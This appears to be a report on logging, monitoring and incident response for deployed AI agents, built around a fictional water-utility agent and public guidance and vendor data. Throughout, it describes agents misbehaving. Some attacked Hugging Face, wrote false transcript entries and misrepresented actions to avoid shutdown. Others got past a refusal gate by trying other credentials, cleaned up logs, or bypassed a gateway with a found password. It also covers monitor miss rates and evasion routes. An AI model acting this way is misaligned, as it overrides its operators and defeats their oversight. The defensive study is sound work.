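NIST, NSA and CISA name four layers to monitor: the model, harness, host and network. In TechRadar, a security vendor's co-founder objects that this list omits identity, meaning the tokens and service accounts through which a deployed agent acts. The omission matters less to developers, the agencies' main audience, because a developer running its own test can usually collect the harness records itself. When a company rents an agent, however, the supplier may hold the trajectory, leaving the company with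 only the logs of its identity provider and of the systems the agent changed.

Participants in NIST's May workshop warned that network, endpoint and identity monitoring may miss prompt injection and changes in a model's behaviour, and recommended also recording activity at the reasoning layer, ExecutiveGov reports. At the water utility, for example, only the model's input would reveal an instruction hidden in a ticket.

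### Joining the records with a trace identifier

A trace identifier is a long random number that the harness creates at the start of a run and attaches to every request. Each step also has its own number and the number of the step that started it. An investigator can search several logs for the trace identifier and use the step numbers to assemble a tree of the whole run, including the work of sub-agents.

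Older equipment may have no place in its logs for the identifier. In the illustration, the gateway records the firewall's log entry number, 88213, which links the two logs. Without that number, the investigator would have to match entries by device, account and time, which requires accurate clocks. The engineer approved the change at 01:41:52 and the gateway made it 15 seconds later. If the firewall's clock were 20 seconds slow, its log would show the change five seconds before the approval.

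The identifier is only a label, and a misdirected agent could attach one from another run, so the gateway should check that the identifier belongs to the run named in the signed token. A program that reaches the firewall without passing through the gateway may leave no identifier.

### A common format: OpenTelemetry

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for records of what software does. It calls the record of one operation a span, and its conventions for generative AI specify how to name spans and their fields. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines one kind of span for a call to a model that generates a response or requests a tool call. The span's name should combine the names of the operation and the model.

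Other conventions cover the Model Context Protocol and agents, including steps such as planning and running a tool. The programming agent Claude Code already uses some of these names, including gen_ai.conversation.id, gen_ai.request.model and gen_ai.tool.name, according to Honeycomb, which sells tools for analysing such data. Shared names would let the utility search the records of agents from two suppliers in the same way.

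The field names are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, found that every release from version 1.37 to 1.41 had changed the generative AI conventions, which still had "Development" status in May. Version 1.37 replaced the field gen_ai.system with gen_ai.provider.name. An alert that searches for the old name would find nothing in new records, and staff might take the lack of alerts to mean that nothing was wrong. TrueFoundry, another vendor, reported that by August the conventions had moved to their own repository and were still in development.

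OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* says that existing tools using version 1.36 or earlier of the conventions should keep emitting the same version by default, to avoid sudden breaks. Users can opt in to the newest version. Two agents in the same organisation may therefore record the same fact under different names, so each record should state which version of the conventions it uses. Software can translate old names into new ones, but the organisation should also keep the original record in case the translation is wrong.

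Records in a common format can still be incomplete. Engineers who use traces to find slow software often keep only a sample, perhaps one run in a hundred, to save money. Sampling is sensible for measuring speed, but a security investigator needs every run, because the harmful one may be among those discarded.

### The agent's account of its own actions

Suppose the utility agent closes ticket 5520 with the message "test complete, port closed again". This message is a claim, which the model may have produced because such tickets usually end that way or because a tool returned an unclear result. The firewall's current settings show whether the port is closed.

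The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using several independent monitoring systems to compare an agent's reports with system logs. They note that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid shutdown, so a mismatch may not be accidental. AI-generated summaries of the evidence call for the same caution. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026) reports that CISA's Logging Reference Architecture, August 2026 guidance for US federal civilian agencies, treats AI outputs as derived data and tells agencies to keep them linked to the original records.

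An agent's recorded reasoning can still help a great deal. It may show which sentence in a ticket the model took as an order, or that the model had recognised a limit before breaking it. Wijk and colleagues used it as their evidence about why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But the reasoning is also text generated by the model, and it may omit something that influenced the action. Some developers supply only a summary of it. Investigators should treat it like a witness statement and compare it with the input and the actions.

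### Why a run may not repeat

An investigator could also test an explanation by running the agent again. If she suspects that a sentence in the ticket caused a firewall change, she can remove the sentence and see whether the agent still makes the change.

However, a single rerun proves little. Small differences in how computers carry out the arithmetic can change the model's output even with its usual randomness switched off. The developer may have replaced the model since, and the telemetry, tickets and router settings will have changed. The investigator therefore needs many reruns from the same starting point. If the agent makes the change in 14 of 20 runs with the sentence and in none of 20 without it, the sentence very probably contributed. If the agent never makes the change, it might still do so in further runs, because an action with a 5% chance per run will be absent from 20 runs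 about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

To replay a run as closely as possible, the utility and its suppliers would need to save:

- the exact model version and its settings, including any number used to start the random choices
- the full input and output of every model call, in order
- the harness, tools and tool descriptions, and the policy in force
- every tool result as the model received it, with its time
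- the agent's memory and files at the start of the run
- a copy of the environment, including the settings of the routers and firewalls
- messages from people and other agents, including approvals and refusals

NIST, NSA and CISA also advise keeping any model weights and intermediate checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) that an investigation requires. The utility depends on the developer to keep them available.

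Staff can also use the saved outputs and tool results to step through the original run without calling the model. This shows what happened that night, whereas reruns only estimate what the agent tends to do. Reruns belong on an isolated copy of the network because the investigator is trying to make the agent repeat the harmful action.

### Detecting changes with a hash chain

All this evidence loses much of its value if somebody could have altered it. A hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length value. A good one makes it practically impossible to find two different inputs with the same value. In a hash chain, each record's hash also depends on the previous hash:

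h_i = H(h_(i−1) || r_i)

Here r_i is record number i, H is the hash function, and || joins two pieces of data end to end. Changing one record therefore changes its hash and every later hash.

A toy version can be checked by hand. Each record is the four-digit number of a port that the utility agent opened. The previous two-digit hash followed by the record makes a six-digit number, and the new hash is the remainder when that number is divided by 97. The chain starts from 00.

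| Record | Port | Joined number | Hash | If someone changes port 22 to 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 8443 | 008443 | 04 | 04 |
| r₂ | 0022 | 040022 | 58 | 040080 gives 19 |
| r₃ | 0443 | 580443 | 92 | 190443 gives 32 |

Someone might want to hide that the agent opened port 22, because administrators use it for remote logins. If they change the second record to port 80 and leave the hashes alone, a checker calculates 19 where the log has 58. If they also replace the 58 with 19, the third record's hash no longer matches. Deleting the second record also fails, because joining 04 to 0443 gives 91 instead of 92.

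The toy function has only 97 possible values, so about one random change in 97 would go undetected. Logging systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values.

### What a hash chain misses

A hash chain cannot reveal an event that was never recorded. If the agent finds a password and logs in to the firewall directly, the gateway creates no record and its chain remains valid. The utility can detect this only by comparing the gateway's records with the firewall's and investigating any firewall entry that has no counterpart at the gateway.

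A hash chain also preserves a false record as reliably as a true one. If the false entries that Wijk and colleagues found in OpenAI's transcripts had already been false when they were added to a chain, every hash would still have matched.

Someone can also cut records off the end of the log. Without r₃, the toy log ends at 58 and each remaining hash is still correct. Because the hash function is public, an attacker who controls the whole log can also change a record and recalculate the hashes. If he changes port 22 to 80 and writes 19 and 32 as the new hashes, the chain passes every check.

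Outside anchoring addresses both problems. The utility regularly sends the latest hash and the number of records to a place that neither the agent nor its administrators can alter, such as a store run by the utility's auditor. If the auditor has "three records, 92", it can detect a log with only two records or one whose last hash is 32.

Records written since the last anchor remain exposed to tampering. With an anchor every minute, that is at most six tool calls for an agent that makes one every ten seconds, or 120 for an agent that makes two a second. Frequent anchors need little storage, since a SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long and one a minute adds up to about 46 kilobytes a day.

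### Who can write to the log

Anchoring shows that a record is missing but cannot restore its contents. The utility also needs a full copy held separately, where the people who run the agent cannot change or delete it. The storage system can block any change or deletion until a set date. CISA's guidance calls for treating the logging infrastructure as critical to security, because an intruder who controls it can hide an attack and corrupt the evidence.

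The agent should not be able to write to the log. The Australian-led guidance describes an update agent with broad write access to company devices. A malicious insider from outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. The agencies recommend denying agents any write access to logs and holding requests to delete logs until a person has reviewed the requests.

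Removing the utility agent's access to the log files would not be sufficient, because the agent can change firewall settings. One setting controls where the firewall sends its log, and another may turn off logging for a particular rule. The gateway must forbid changes to either. Firewalls and routers also tend to have little storage and overwrite old entries, so an agent could erase evidence by causing thousands of harmless events. Immediately sending each entry to the separate store prevents that.

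An agent that its operator has shut out of the logs can still write or delete entries if it finds a credential that allows this. The secrets that OpenAI's agents read in July included some belonging to the company's monitoring tool. The log store should therefore accept new entries only from named machines, and no credential the agent can reach should allow deletion.

### Privacy and leaked secrets

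A complete record of an agent's input may contain customers' addresses from repair tickets, employees' shift patterns, and maps of the network. Participants in the NIST workshop saw a tension between keeping prompts, outputs and tool records for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them, according to MeriTalk. In its August post on agents and identity, NIST warned that credentials may remain in plain text in settings files and logs, according to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*. If the utility agent reads an old configuration file containing an administrator's password, a full log will contain the password too.

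A filter can replace passwords and tokens before the log system stores the text. It should replace each with a keyed hash, a hash that also depends on a secret key, so that an investigator can see that the agent used the same password twice without learning the password. An ordinary hash is riskier because a thief could guess common passwords, hash them and compare the results with the log. The filter should change as little other text as possible, or it might remove the injected sentence that explains the incident.

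Personal data needs a different arrangement, because investigators may have to read it and the utility may later have to delete it. The utility can encrypt the full texts in a restricted store and put only their keyed hashes in the main log. Routine searches then don't expose customers' addresses, and the utility can require a second person's approval to open a full text. Deleting a text doesn't break the hash chain, which contains only the text's hash. But the utility can then no longer find out what the ticket said, so somebody has to decide how long that evidence is worth keeping.

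Incidents can take months to be detected, disclosed or confirmed. The TechRadar article lists a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to Philadelphia police, which went undetected for 72 days, a breach in Australia that OpenAI gave notice of after 84 days, and a breach of three companies that Google took about four months to confirm. An organisation that keeps logs for 90 days would have had six days left to save the evidence in the Australian case and would have lost it in Google's. Help Net Security reports that the US federal baseline is six months of searchable logs and a year of retrievable ones. That would have covered all three cases, though legal duties may require longer retention.

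### How much storage a full log needs

Much of the repetition in an agent's log comes from saving each model input in full, because the harness resends the whole history at every step.

Suppose a run at the utility has 100 model calls. The instructions and tool descriptions take up 20 kilobytes, and each step adds 5 kilobytes of output and tool results. With n calls, a starting text of size c and an addition of size d per step, the inputs add up to

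n × c + d × n(n − 1)/2 = 100 × 20 + 5 × 4,950 = 26,750 kilobytes,

or about 27 megabytes. Storing each piece of text once takes only c + n × d = 520 kilobytes, about one-fiftieth as much, and the harness can still reconstruct every input from an ordered list of the pieces.

| What the utility stores, at ten runs a night | Per night | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Every model input in full | 268 MB | 98 GB |
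| Each piece of text once | 5.2 MB | 1.9 GB |
| A full 20 GB copy of the environment for each run | 200 GB | 73 TB |
| 100 MB of changes to a shared copy for each run | 1 GB | 365 GB |

Storing text would also be cheap for larger organisations. *KI-Agenten handeln über ihren Auftrag hinaus*, an announcement by the security vendor BeyondTrust, reports that programming agents requested 1.28 million shell commands in four weeks, from about 132,000 prompts. If each command and its result took up 5 kilobytes, that would come to 6.4 gigabytes, or about 83 gigabytes a year. The count is the vendor's own, and long outputs would raise the total, but even ten times as much would fit on one ordinary disk.

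Storage space is therefore a weak reason to leave out tool calls or model text, but a good reason to limit how much space saved environments take up. Keeping everything immediately searchable costs more than keeping it on a disk. CISA's guidance distinguishes between data that must be immediately searchable, data that staff only need to be able to retrieve, and evidence that nobody may alter. It also warns against making the security team's search platform the only permanent copy, because the platform may shorten or rearrange records when importing them.

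Even a complete log may be inadequate for an investigation if its entries arrive late or have unreliable timestamps. CISA's guidance includes a checklist for testing whether logs work. The utility could run a small version of this test each month by choosing one firewall change at random and asking someone who was not on shift to answer the five questions from the records alone.

### NIST's plans for its log guidance

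NIST last finalized SP 800-92, its guide to log management, in September 2006, according to NIST, long before AI agents. A draft revision, the *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide*, came out in 2023, and NIST was still addressing public comments on it in March 2026. The draft would fill little of the gap for agents because it covers planning. NIST's *Log Management* states that deploying log technology and using the data are outside the draft's scope.

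After the May workshop, NIST said it would examine how logging should change to help detect and investigate AI incidents. MeriTalk reports that the work could lead to an update to SP 800-92 or additional resources, covering events in a model's life cycle, telemetry, the origin of data and models, and forensic evidence. NIST also plans to look at how organisations can share sensitive technical evidence, and may develop common practices for tracing what AI systems do. It has set no deadlines for this work.

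## How can harmful actions be noticed in time to stop them?

A log helps stop a harmful action only if a person or program examines it while the agent is still running. A monitor can check a tool call before the gateway carries it out, or alert staff afterward. Either way, it has to find the few harmful calls among many harmless ones before the agent does much damage.

### Rules, baselines, AI models and canaries

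| Monitor | What it catches | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Actions that somebody thought to forbid | New kinds of harm, and harm done through permitted actions | Staff time to write and update the rules |
| Statistical baseline | Unusual amounts, times or destinations | A single harmful call that looks routine | False alerts whenever normal work changes |
| AI model that reads trajectories | Actions that make no sense for the task | Many cases where it is unclear what the user authorized | Computing, delay and false alerts |
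| Canary, a decoy file or credential | An agent searching where no task should take it | Any harm that does not involve the decoy | Little, apart from keeping staff and routine software away from it |

The gateway's permission rules also help with monitoring, because a refused call may be a sign of trouble. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents, in some runs with a gate that refused destructive operations. The gate denied requests in 5 of 90 steps. In one case, an agent using a DeepSeek model tried to run a purge command, and the gate refused it seven times. In its final message, the agent disclosed that it had tried several credentials, including an administrator's token from a backup file. None of these attempts appeared in the simulated server's log. A single refusal may only mean that the agent took a clumsy step, but a series of refusals with different credentials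 should alert a person immediately.

A statistical baseline describes an account's usual activity in numbers. Suppose the utility agent reads router settings about 40 times a night, with a standard deviation of 8. The utility could set an alert for any night with fewer than 16 or more than 64 readings, limits that are three standard deviations from the average. If the counts follow a normal distribution, chance will trigger this alert on 0.27% of nights. A utility that tracks 500 such counts would get an average of one or two false alerts a night.

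Darktrace warns that maintenance, supplier access and equipment failovers keep changing what is normal on industrial networks, so a baseline drawn from a short period produces noisy results. The company sells anomaly detection and has a commercial interest in more elaborate products, but its point applies even more to agents, whose activity varies with the task and may change suddenly with a new model version.

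An AI monitor can compare an action with the task. Opening port 8443 makes sense when the utility agent is testing the telemetry collector, but not when it is repairing router 7. A baseline might treat the change as normal in both cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a monitor for the company's programming agent. Read-only tools and edits inside the user's project run unchecked. For everything else, a classifier running on Sonnet 4.6 receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and decides whether the user authorized the action.

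Some monitors also read the agent's reasoning, which may reveal a harmful plan before the agent acts on it. However, developers report that reasoning traces are less dependable in their newest models, so an organisation should not rely on them alone. Anthropic withholds the reasoning from its classifier and considers monitoring with and without it complementary, since an action may look harmless when the reasoning behind it is not, or vice versa.

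A canary is a decoy that triggers an alert when touched, so nobody has to judge what is normal. The invented utility could leave a fake administrator's password in an old configuration file and set the firewalls to raise an alert whenever anyone tries it. Tracebit, which sells canaries, argues that any contact with a decoy is a strong signal because normal operations never touch it. But an agent that reads whole folders to find one setting might open the file during normal work, so an attempt to log in with the fake password is much stronger evidence of misuse. The canary would not detect an agent that opened the wrong port with its own valid token.

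### Why most alerts are false

Suppose an organisation's agents make 100,000 tool calls a day, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful calls and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones.

- Harmful calls flagged: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- Harmless calls flagged: 99,990 × 0.005 ≈ 500
- Share of alerts that are real: 9 ÷ 509 ≈ 1.8%

At five minutes per alert, checking all 509 takes about 42 hours, which is more than a full day's work for five people. Improving the catch rate would hardly help, because even a perfect rate would catch only one more harmful call. Halving the false-positive rate, the share of harmless calls that the monitor flags, would remove 250 alerts.

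*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that 39.4% to 57.9% of the alarms from mainstream agent monitors were raised on safe runs. That is much lower than the 98% in the example, but the share depends on how common unsafe runs are in the data. Test sets usually contain far more of them than ordinary traffic, so a larger share of the same monitors' alarms would probably be false in daily use. The paper also warns that people become less willing to respond after repeated false alarms.

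An organisation can add a second, slower check on whatever the monitor flags, or apply the monitor only to calls that could do serious harm. In the table, the second check keeps 95% of the real alerts and 4% of the false ones. The narrower scope covers 2,000 calls that change a system, including 9 of the 10 harmful calls.

| Arrangement | Harmful calls flagged | Harmless calls flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
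|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor on every call | 9.0 | 500 | 1.8% |
| With a second check | 8.6 | 20 | 30% |
| With a narrower scope | 8.1 | 10 | 45% |
| With both | 7.7 | 0.4 | 95% |

Each improvement means missing some of the harmful calls. The figures assume that the second check's mistakes are independent of the monitor's. If the second check reads the same text and runs on the same model, it may repeat many of the monitor's errors.

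Anthropic's classifier shows a similar trade-off. A fast filter answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags a call, the same model checks the call again, this time reasoning at length. The filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 harmless calls by Anthropic's employees. The slower check cut this to 0.4%, but it also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. At these rates, the organisation with 100,000 calls a day would have about 8,500 flags from the filter and about 410 after the slower check, 8 of them for dangerous actions. That is still too many for one person to review. Anthropic instead returns each refusal to the agent with a reason, and the agent usually finds another way to do the job.

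A monitor can become unusable if it is applied to actions it wasn't trained to assess. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system that includes a small classifier trained to recognise prompt injection in text. When the classifier checked every type of action, the system blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions. The classifier caused 14 of these errors because it was trained on prose but applied to file operations and emails. When the designers sent the types it handled badly to a different evaluator, the system blocked none of the 50. But a test this small cannot rule out a false-positive rate of about 6%, which would mean 6,000 wrong blocks in 100,000 legitimate calls.

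### Blocking before an action or reviewing it afterwards

When a monitor only raises an alert, the agent keeps working until somebody stops it. The number of actions it takes in that time is

actions before containment = action rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop)

The utility agent makes one call every ten seconds, or six a minute. The times below are assumptions for the illustration.

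| Arrangement | Detect | Decide | Stop | Calls before containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff review the logs every hour | up to 60 min | 15 min | 5 min | up to 480 |
| A live monitor alerts the engineer on call | 1 min | 15 min | 5 min | 126 |
| A live monitor stops the agent automatically | 1 min | 0 | 10 s | 7 |
| A monitor blocks the call before execution | before the call | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that makes two calls a second would make 20 times as many, so it would make 140 calls even with the automatic stop. The last row applies only to calls that the monitor flags as harmful.

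Once a live monitor is in place, most of the delay comes from people. OpenAI took hours to act on its alert of 19 July, so raising it a minute earlier would have made almost no difference. Letting the gateway stop an agent removes the time people take to decide, but false alerts then interrupt real work. A single call can erase a database, as happened at PocketOS, so the number of calls is a poor measure of harm, and an action that nobody can undo has to be checked before it runs.

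Blocking has drawbacks, because every check delays a call and false positives add up over a long run. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a run of 100 checked calls has a 33% chance of at least one wrong refusal (1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33). That is one reason Anthropic doesn't end a run at the first refusal. After three refusals in a row or 20 in total, its software asks the user to decide, or ends the run if no user is present. The utility agent works at night, so a strict limit like this could leave a repair half finished. The utility would need to decide beforehand what the gateway does in that case.

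Reviewing a run afterwards allows a slower, more thorough check of the whole trajectory, including steps that look harmless one at a time. OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents this way, with a system built on GPT-5.4. According to IT Brief UK, the system reviews each interaction within 30 minutes after it ends, and covered tens of millions of trajectories in five months without finding a real case at the highest severity level. That count comes from the monitor itself, so it does not show how many cases were missed. It also concerns coding work, not security evaluations like the one from which agents attacked Hugging Face.

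If the utility agent worked for two hours, it would make all 720 calls before such a review began. The review could still help stop other runs with the same fault, or find a program the agent had left running. OpenAI hopes reviews will eventually be fast enough to check actions before an agent takes them. The utility could use both methods, checking every change to a router or firewall beforehand and reviewing the readings the next morning.

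### How well monitors have performed

Most of the detailed results concern Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds comparisons with human reviewers and results from attacks designed by outside companies. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a separate test with ambiguous requests.

| Test | Monitor | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions flagged |
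|---|---|---|---|
| 52 real overeager actions; 10,000 ordinary calls | Auto mode, Sonnet 4.6 | 17% | 0.4% |
| 253 actions from 128 ambiguous scenarios | Auto mode, Sonnet 4.6 | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| One dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions | Auto mode, August 2026 | 11% | Not reported |
| The same 1,053 commands | Human testers | 86.4% | Not reported |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | Auto mode after improvements | 7% | Not reported |

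The miss rates of 17% and 81% come from very different tests. Anthropic took its 52 cases from real sessions in which an employee refused an action or somebody flagged it later. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The scenarios in BestHub's report focus on this weakness by placing authorized and unauthorized targets side by side in tasks such as cleaning up branches and restarting services.

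The miss rate is higher partly because auto mode allows some types of action without a check. BestHub's figures imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached the classifier. The classifier missed 70.3% of the harmful actions it did examine. Another Claude model labelled the actions, with human verification, so some labels may be wrong. An operator whose staff give vague instructions can still expect results closer to this test than to Anthropic's.

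To compare auto mode with people, a research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused only 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which supports asking people less often. However, the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so an engineer who approves two firewall changes a night may do much better. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that auto mode is better than constant approvals but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone ahead. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

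Anthropic also commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try prompt injections on several agents. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the monitor works, because the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09% without it. OpenAI's automatic review had a clearer effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, reducing the attack success rate by about two-thirds, from 19.03% when the model had full access to 5.83%. OpenAI has since released a newer version of that review.

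### Monitoring every layer, and testing the monitors

Two of the ten practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October concern detection. Practice 3 covers monitoring for unexpected activity, and practice 4 covers validating and securing the monitors. According to the National Law Review, organisations should first define each agent's security boundary and intended scope of action. Departures from these limits are hard to detect if the limits aren't written down. Organisations should then monitor every layer from the model to the network, using both programmed checks and real-time monitors, and place canaries to detect agents that have escaped their boundaries.

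Each of these layers may show only part of an event. If the utility agent writes a script that logs in to a firewall with the old administrator's password, the harness records that the agent ran a script, the host records a new program, and the network records an encrypted connection. The account name appears in the firewall's own log. The security vendor's co-founder who objected in TechRadar that the agencies' layers lacked identity records recommends building a baseline of each agent identity's normal activity in the systems where it acts. An administrator's login from the agent's machine would then stand out because it had never happened before.

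Practice 4 addresses the risk that a monitor may fail or be attacked. The agencies advise organisations to keep agents away from monitoring processes and to assume that the output monitors read may contain exploits aimed at the monitors. An AI monitor that reads a malicious ticket faces the same risk of prompt injection as the agent. Anthropic's classifier therefore never receives tool results or the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow a bad call. Including both made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Without tool results, however, it cannot tell whether a job number came from a search result or the agent made it up.

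The agencies also want organisations to test their monitors with people and AI systems. For example, Apollo Research gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks on auto mode, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again with attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The unseen attacks matter because a developer can easily block the known ones without improving anything else.

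The utility could stage 20 harmless test events, such as logins with the fake password, without telling the night shift. Even if the monitor catches all 20, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14% (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05), so one successful exercise is weak evidence that it is reliable. The exercise should continue until a person responds, because detection also depends on the staff. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) describes simulated attacks at two critical infrastructure organisations. One security team flagged nothing while CISA's testers moved through its systems, and the other caught and isolated the first intrusion. The tests were not about AI agents, but the same kind of team would receive an alert about an agent.

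A monitor that sends no alerts may be broken. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies call for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering as well as harmful activity. At the utility, the monitor could send the gateway a signed message every 30 seconds. If two in a row failed to arrive, the gateway would refuse all changes and only let the agent read telemetry.

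### Why monitoring is hard to put into practice

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects obstacles from 87 papers and three workshops that NIST held in 2025. More than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts took part. The paper catalogues problems and opinions about AI systems in general and does not test solutions. NIST published it in March, before its workshop on AI incidents and the October practices.

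Participants said they lacked trusted standards for monitoring, and one asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial tools. Common tools are also hard to build because the right measures depend on the use. *Parallax* gives a small example of this, a classifier that failed when its designers moved it from text to actions. A water utility therefore cannot assume that error rates from coding tests will hold for its routers.

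Limited visibility also makes harmful actions harder to notice. A deployer that rents a model may not see its reasoning or know what it was trained on, while the developer may not know how customers use it. Activity logs can contain personal data that the law or a contract prevents either of them from sharing. Rao and colleagues also list immature agent identifiers among the gaps. Some employees use AI services through personal accounts, which their employer may not be able to monitor.

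Monitoring also needs computing power and qualified staff, and competition encourages companies to release products before the oversight is ready. As more people use a system, human reviewers may not keep up with its speed and complexity. Automated monitors reduce that burden, but somebody still has to check them and act on what they find. One participant said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Without a plan, the agent continues to act while staff work out who may stop it, which at the utility allows another 60 calls every ten minutes.

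## What should responders do when an agent causes an incident?

Responders have to stop the agent, cut off its access, save the evidence and remove whatever it left behind. They then rebuild the affected systems and test them before anyone restarts the agent. Most of these steps come from ordinary incident response, but an agent keeps acting while staff discuss what it did, and a careless shutdown can destroy evidence or leave work half finished.

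### Stopping the run before the cause is clear

Responders should spend only minutes on a first look at the cause, so they can decide what else to stop besides the run that triggered the alert.

| Possible cause | Early sign in the records | What to stop besides the run |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider steered the agent | The action matches a sentence in a ticket, email or web page the agent read | Every run that can read the same text |
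| The agent exceeded its task | The gateway refused a call, and the agent then tried another route | Every run with the same model and harness |
| Somebody granted too much permission | The policy allowed the call | Every agent and program with the same permission |

These signs can mislead, and an incident may have several causes. If responders cannot identify the cause within a few minutes, they should stop all three groups, even though this will interrupt work.

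According to the National Law Review, NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations in their October guidance to shut down affected trajectories automatically and pause similar agents (practice 6). They also advise investigators to check whether similar agents took part or had the same control failure (practice 5). Stopping only one of the agents that attacked Hugging Face would have achieved little.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes automated circuit breakers, which cut off an AI system when it crosses a set limit, for accidental loss of control, and gradually escalating measures for adversarial loss of control. The paper deals with much more serious events than a changed firewall rule, but an automatic stop also suits the first minutes of a small incident, when nobody knows the cause. The paper also cites research in which AI systems resisted shutdown, which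 is a good reason to put the stop control where the agent cannot reach it.

### Why isolating one machine may not stop the agent

Staff can often contain malware by disconnecting the infected laptop. An agent acts through other systems, and participants in NIST's May workshop warned that isolating a single host may not prevent further unauthorized activity, ExecutiveGov reports.

If staff at the fictional water utility disconnect the machine that runs the utility agent, a sub-agent may still be working on another server with its own token. The agent may also have scheduled a job in the ticket system for four o'clock, or left a message that another agent will read and act on. In July, OpenAI's agents also had a foothold in an application outside the company's network, and closing only their sandboxes would have left that foothold open.

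Workshop participants therefore discussed containing an agent by listing every permission it holds or may have picked up, and withdrawing each one at the service that accepts it. For the utility agent, responders would tell the authorization server to stop issuing it tokens, block the agent at the gateway, disable its ticket account, cancel its scheduled jobs and change any password it could have read. Tokens already issued may keep working until they expire.

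An organisation can revoke only the credentials it controls, and practice 6 limits its advice to those. As the security vendor's co-founder points out in TechRadar, the owners of other affected systems have to revoke the rest. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* describes a recent case, taken from an article sponsored by BeyondTrust, which sells identity security. OpenCode told some users of its hosted service that their access keys for outside AI providers had been exposed from 17 October. It said 1.4% of users were affected. Some users reported unauthorized charges of up to $1,700 in one night. Only the account owners could cancel those keys with the providers, and an owner might not have known about the leak.

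Responders also need proof that the stop worked. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a hypothetical military logistics system whose main screen confirms a stop order while a delegated agent keeps changing shipments through another service. At the utility, staff should check the firewall, router and ticket system logs for new actions, because the harness could report a successful stop while a program it launched is still running.

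### Saving evidence before a shutdown

Switching off a machine erases its working memory, which may contain open connections, a decrypted password or a program that the agent never saved to disk. The harness normally destroys single-use environments at the end of a run, so an emergency stop could delete the evidence in them unless it also cancels the clean-up.

Freezing the run is usually better than killing it. The gateway blocks further calls, the harness stops sending input to the model, and the host suspends every program the agent started. Staff can then copy the memory and disk. SC Media likewise recommends collecting evidence specific to the agent before further changes obscure what it did.

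Stopping an agent suddenly can also do damage. Saul (2026) warns in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* that it may corrupt the state of systems that depend on the agent, and that improvised containment can cause more damage than the attacker. For example, freezing the utility agent after it has closed a router's old port but before it has opened the new one disconnects a pumping station. The gateway should be able to finish or reverse the change without the agent. Some physical systems need more elaborate rules for stopping safely.

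Saul suggests that organisations prepare a decision tree for each AI component. The tree would list the ways to contain the component, including revoking its access, rolling it back, isolating it, disabling it or switching to a fallback. It should also list doing nothing, because that has a cost too. For each option, the organisation would record the business cost and who may accept it.

Practice 5 covers the logs and model versions that investigators need and how to interpret them. It recommends that people verify the key facts and that models from outside the family that caused the incident cross-check the analysis. For the Hugging Face transcripts, that would have meant checking GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis with a model from another family.

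### A playbook for the utility agent

In this illustration, the utility agent is investigating data loss at router 7 when it finds an old administrator's password. It logs in to the office firewall directly and switches off rule 22, which blocks connections from the internet to the telemetry server. The gateway has no record of the change because the agent bypassed it. However, a monitor compares the firewall's log with the gateway's every minute.

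| Time | What happens | Who decides | What the utility saves or reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:14:00 | The agent switches off rule 22 | Nobody authorized it | The firewall sends its log entry to the separate store |
| 02:14:40 | The monitor finds a change with no gateway record. The gateway blocks all runs of the agent, and the authorization server stops issuing tokens to it | Automatic | The gateway logs every refused call |
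| 02:14:50 | The host freezes the run and its sub-agents and cancels the clean-up | Automatic | Memory, disk, trajectory and list of open connections |
| 02:16 | A separate program switches rule 22 back on | Automatic, with advance approval from the head of operations | A copy of the altered settings, made before the repair |
| 02:30 | The engineer on call declares an incident, changes the administrator passwords and disconnects the agent's machine without switching it off | Engineer on call | The old password no longer works |
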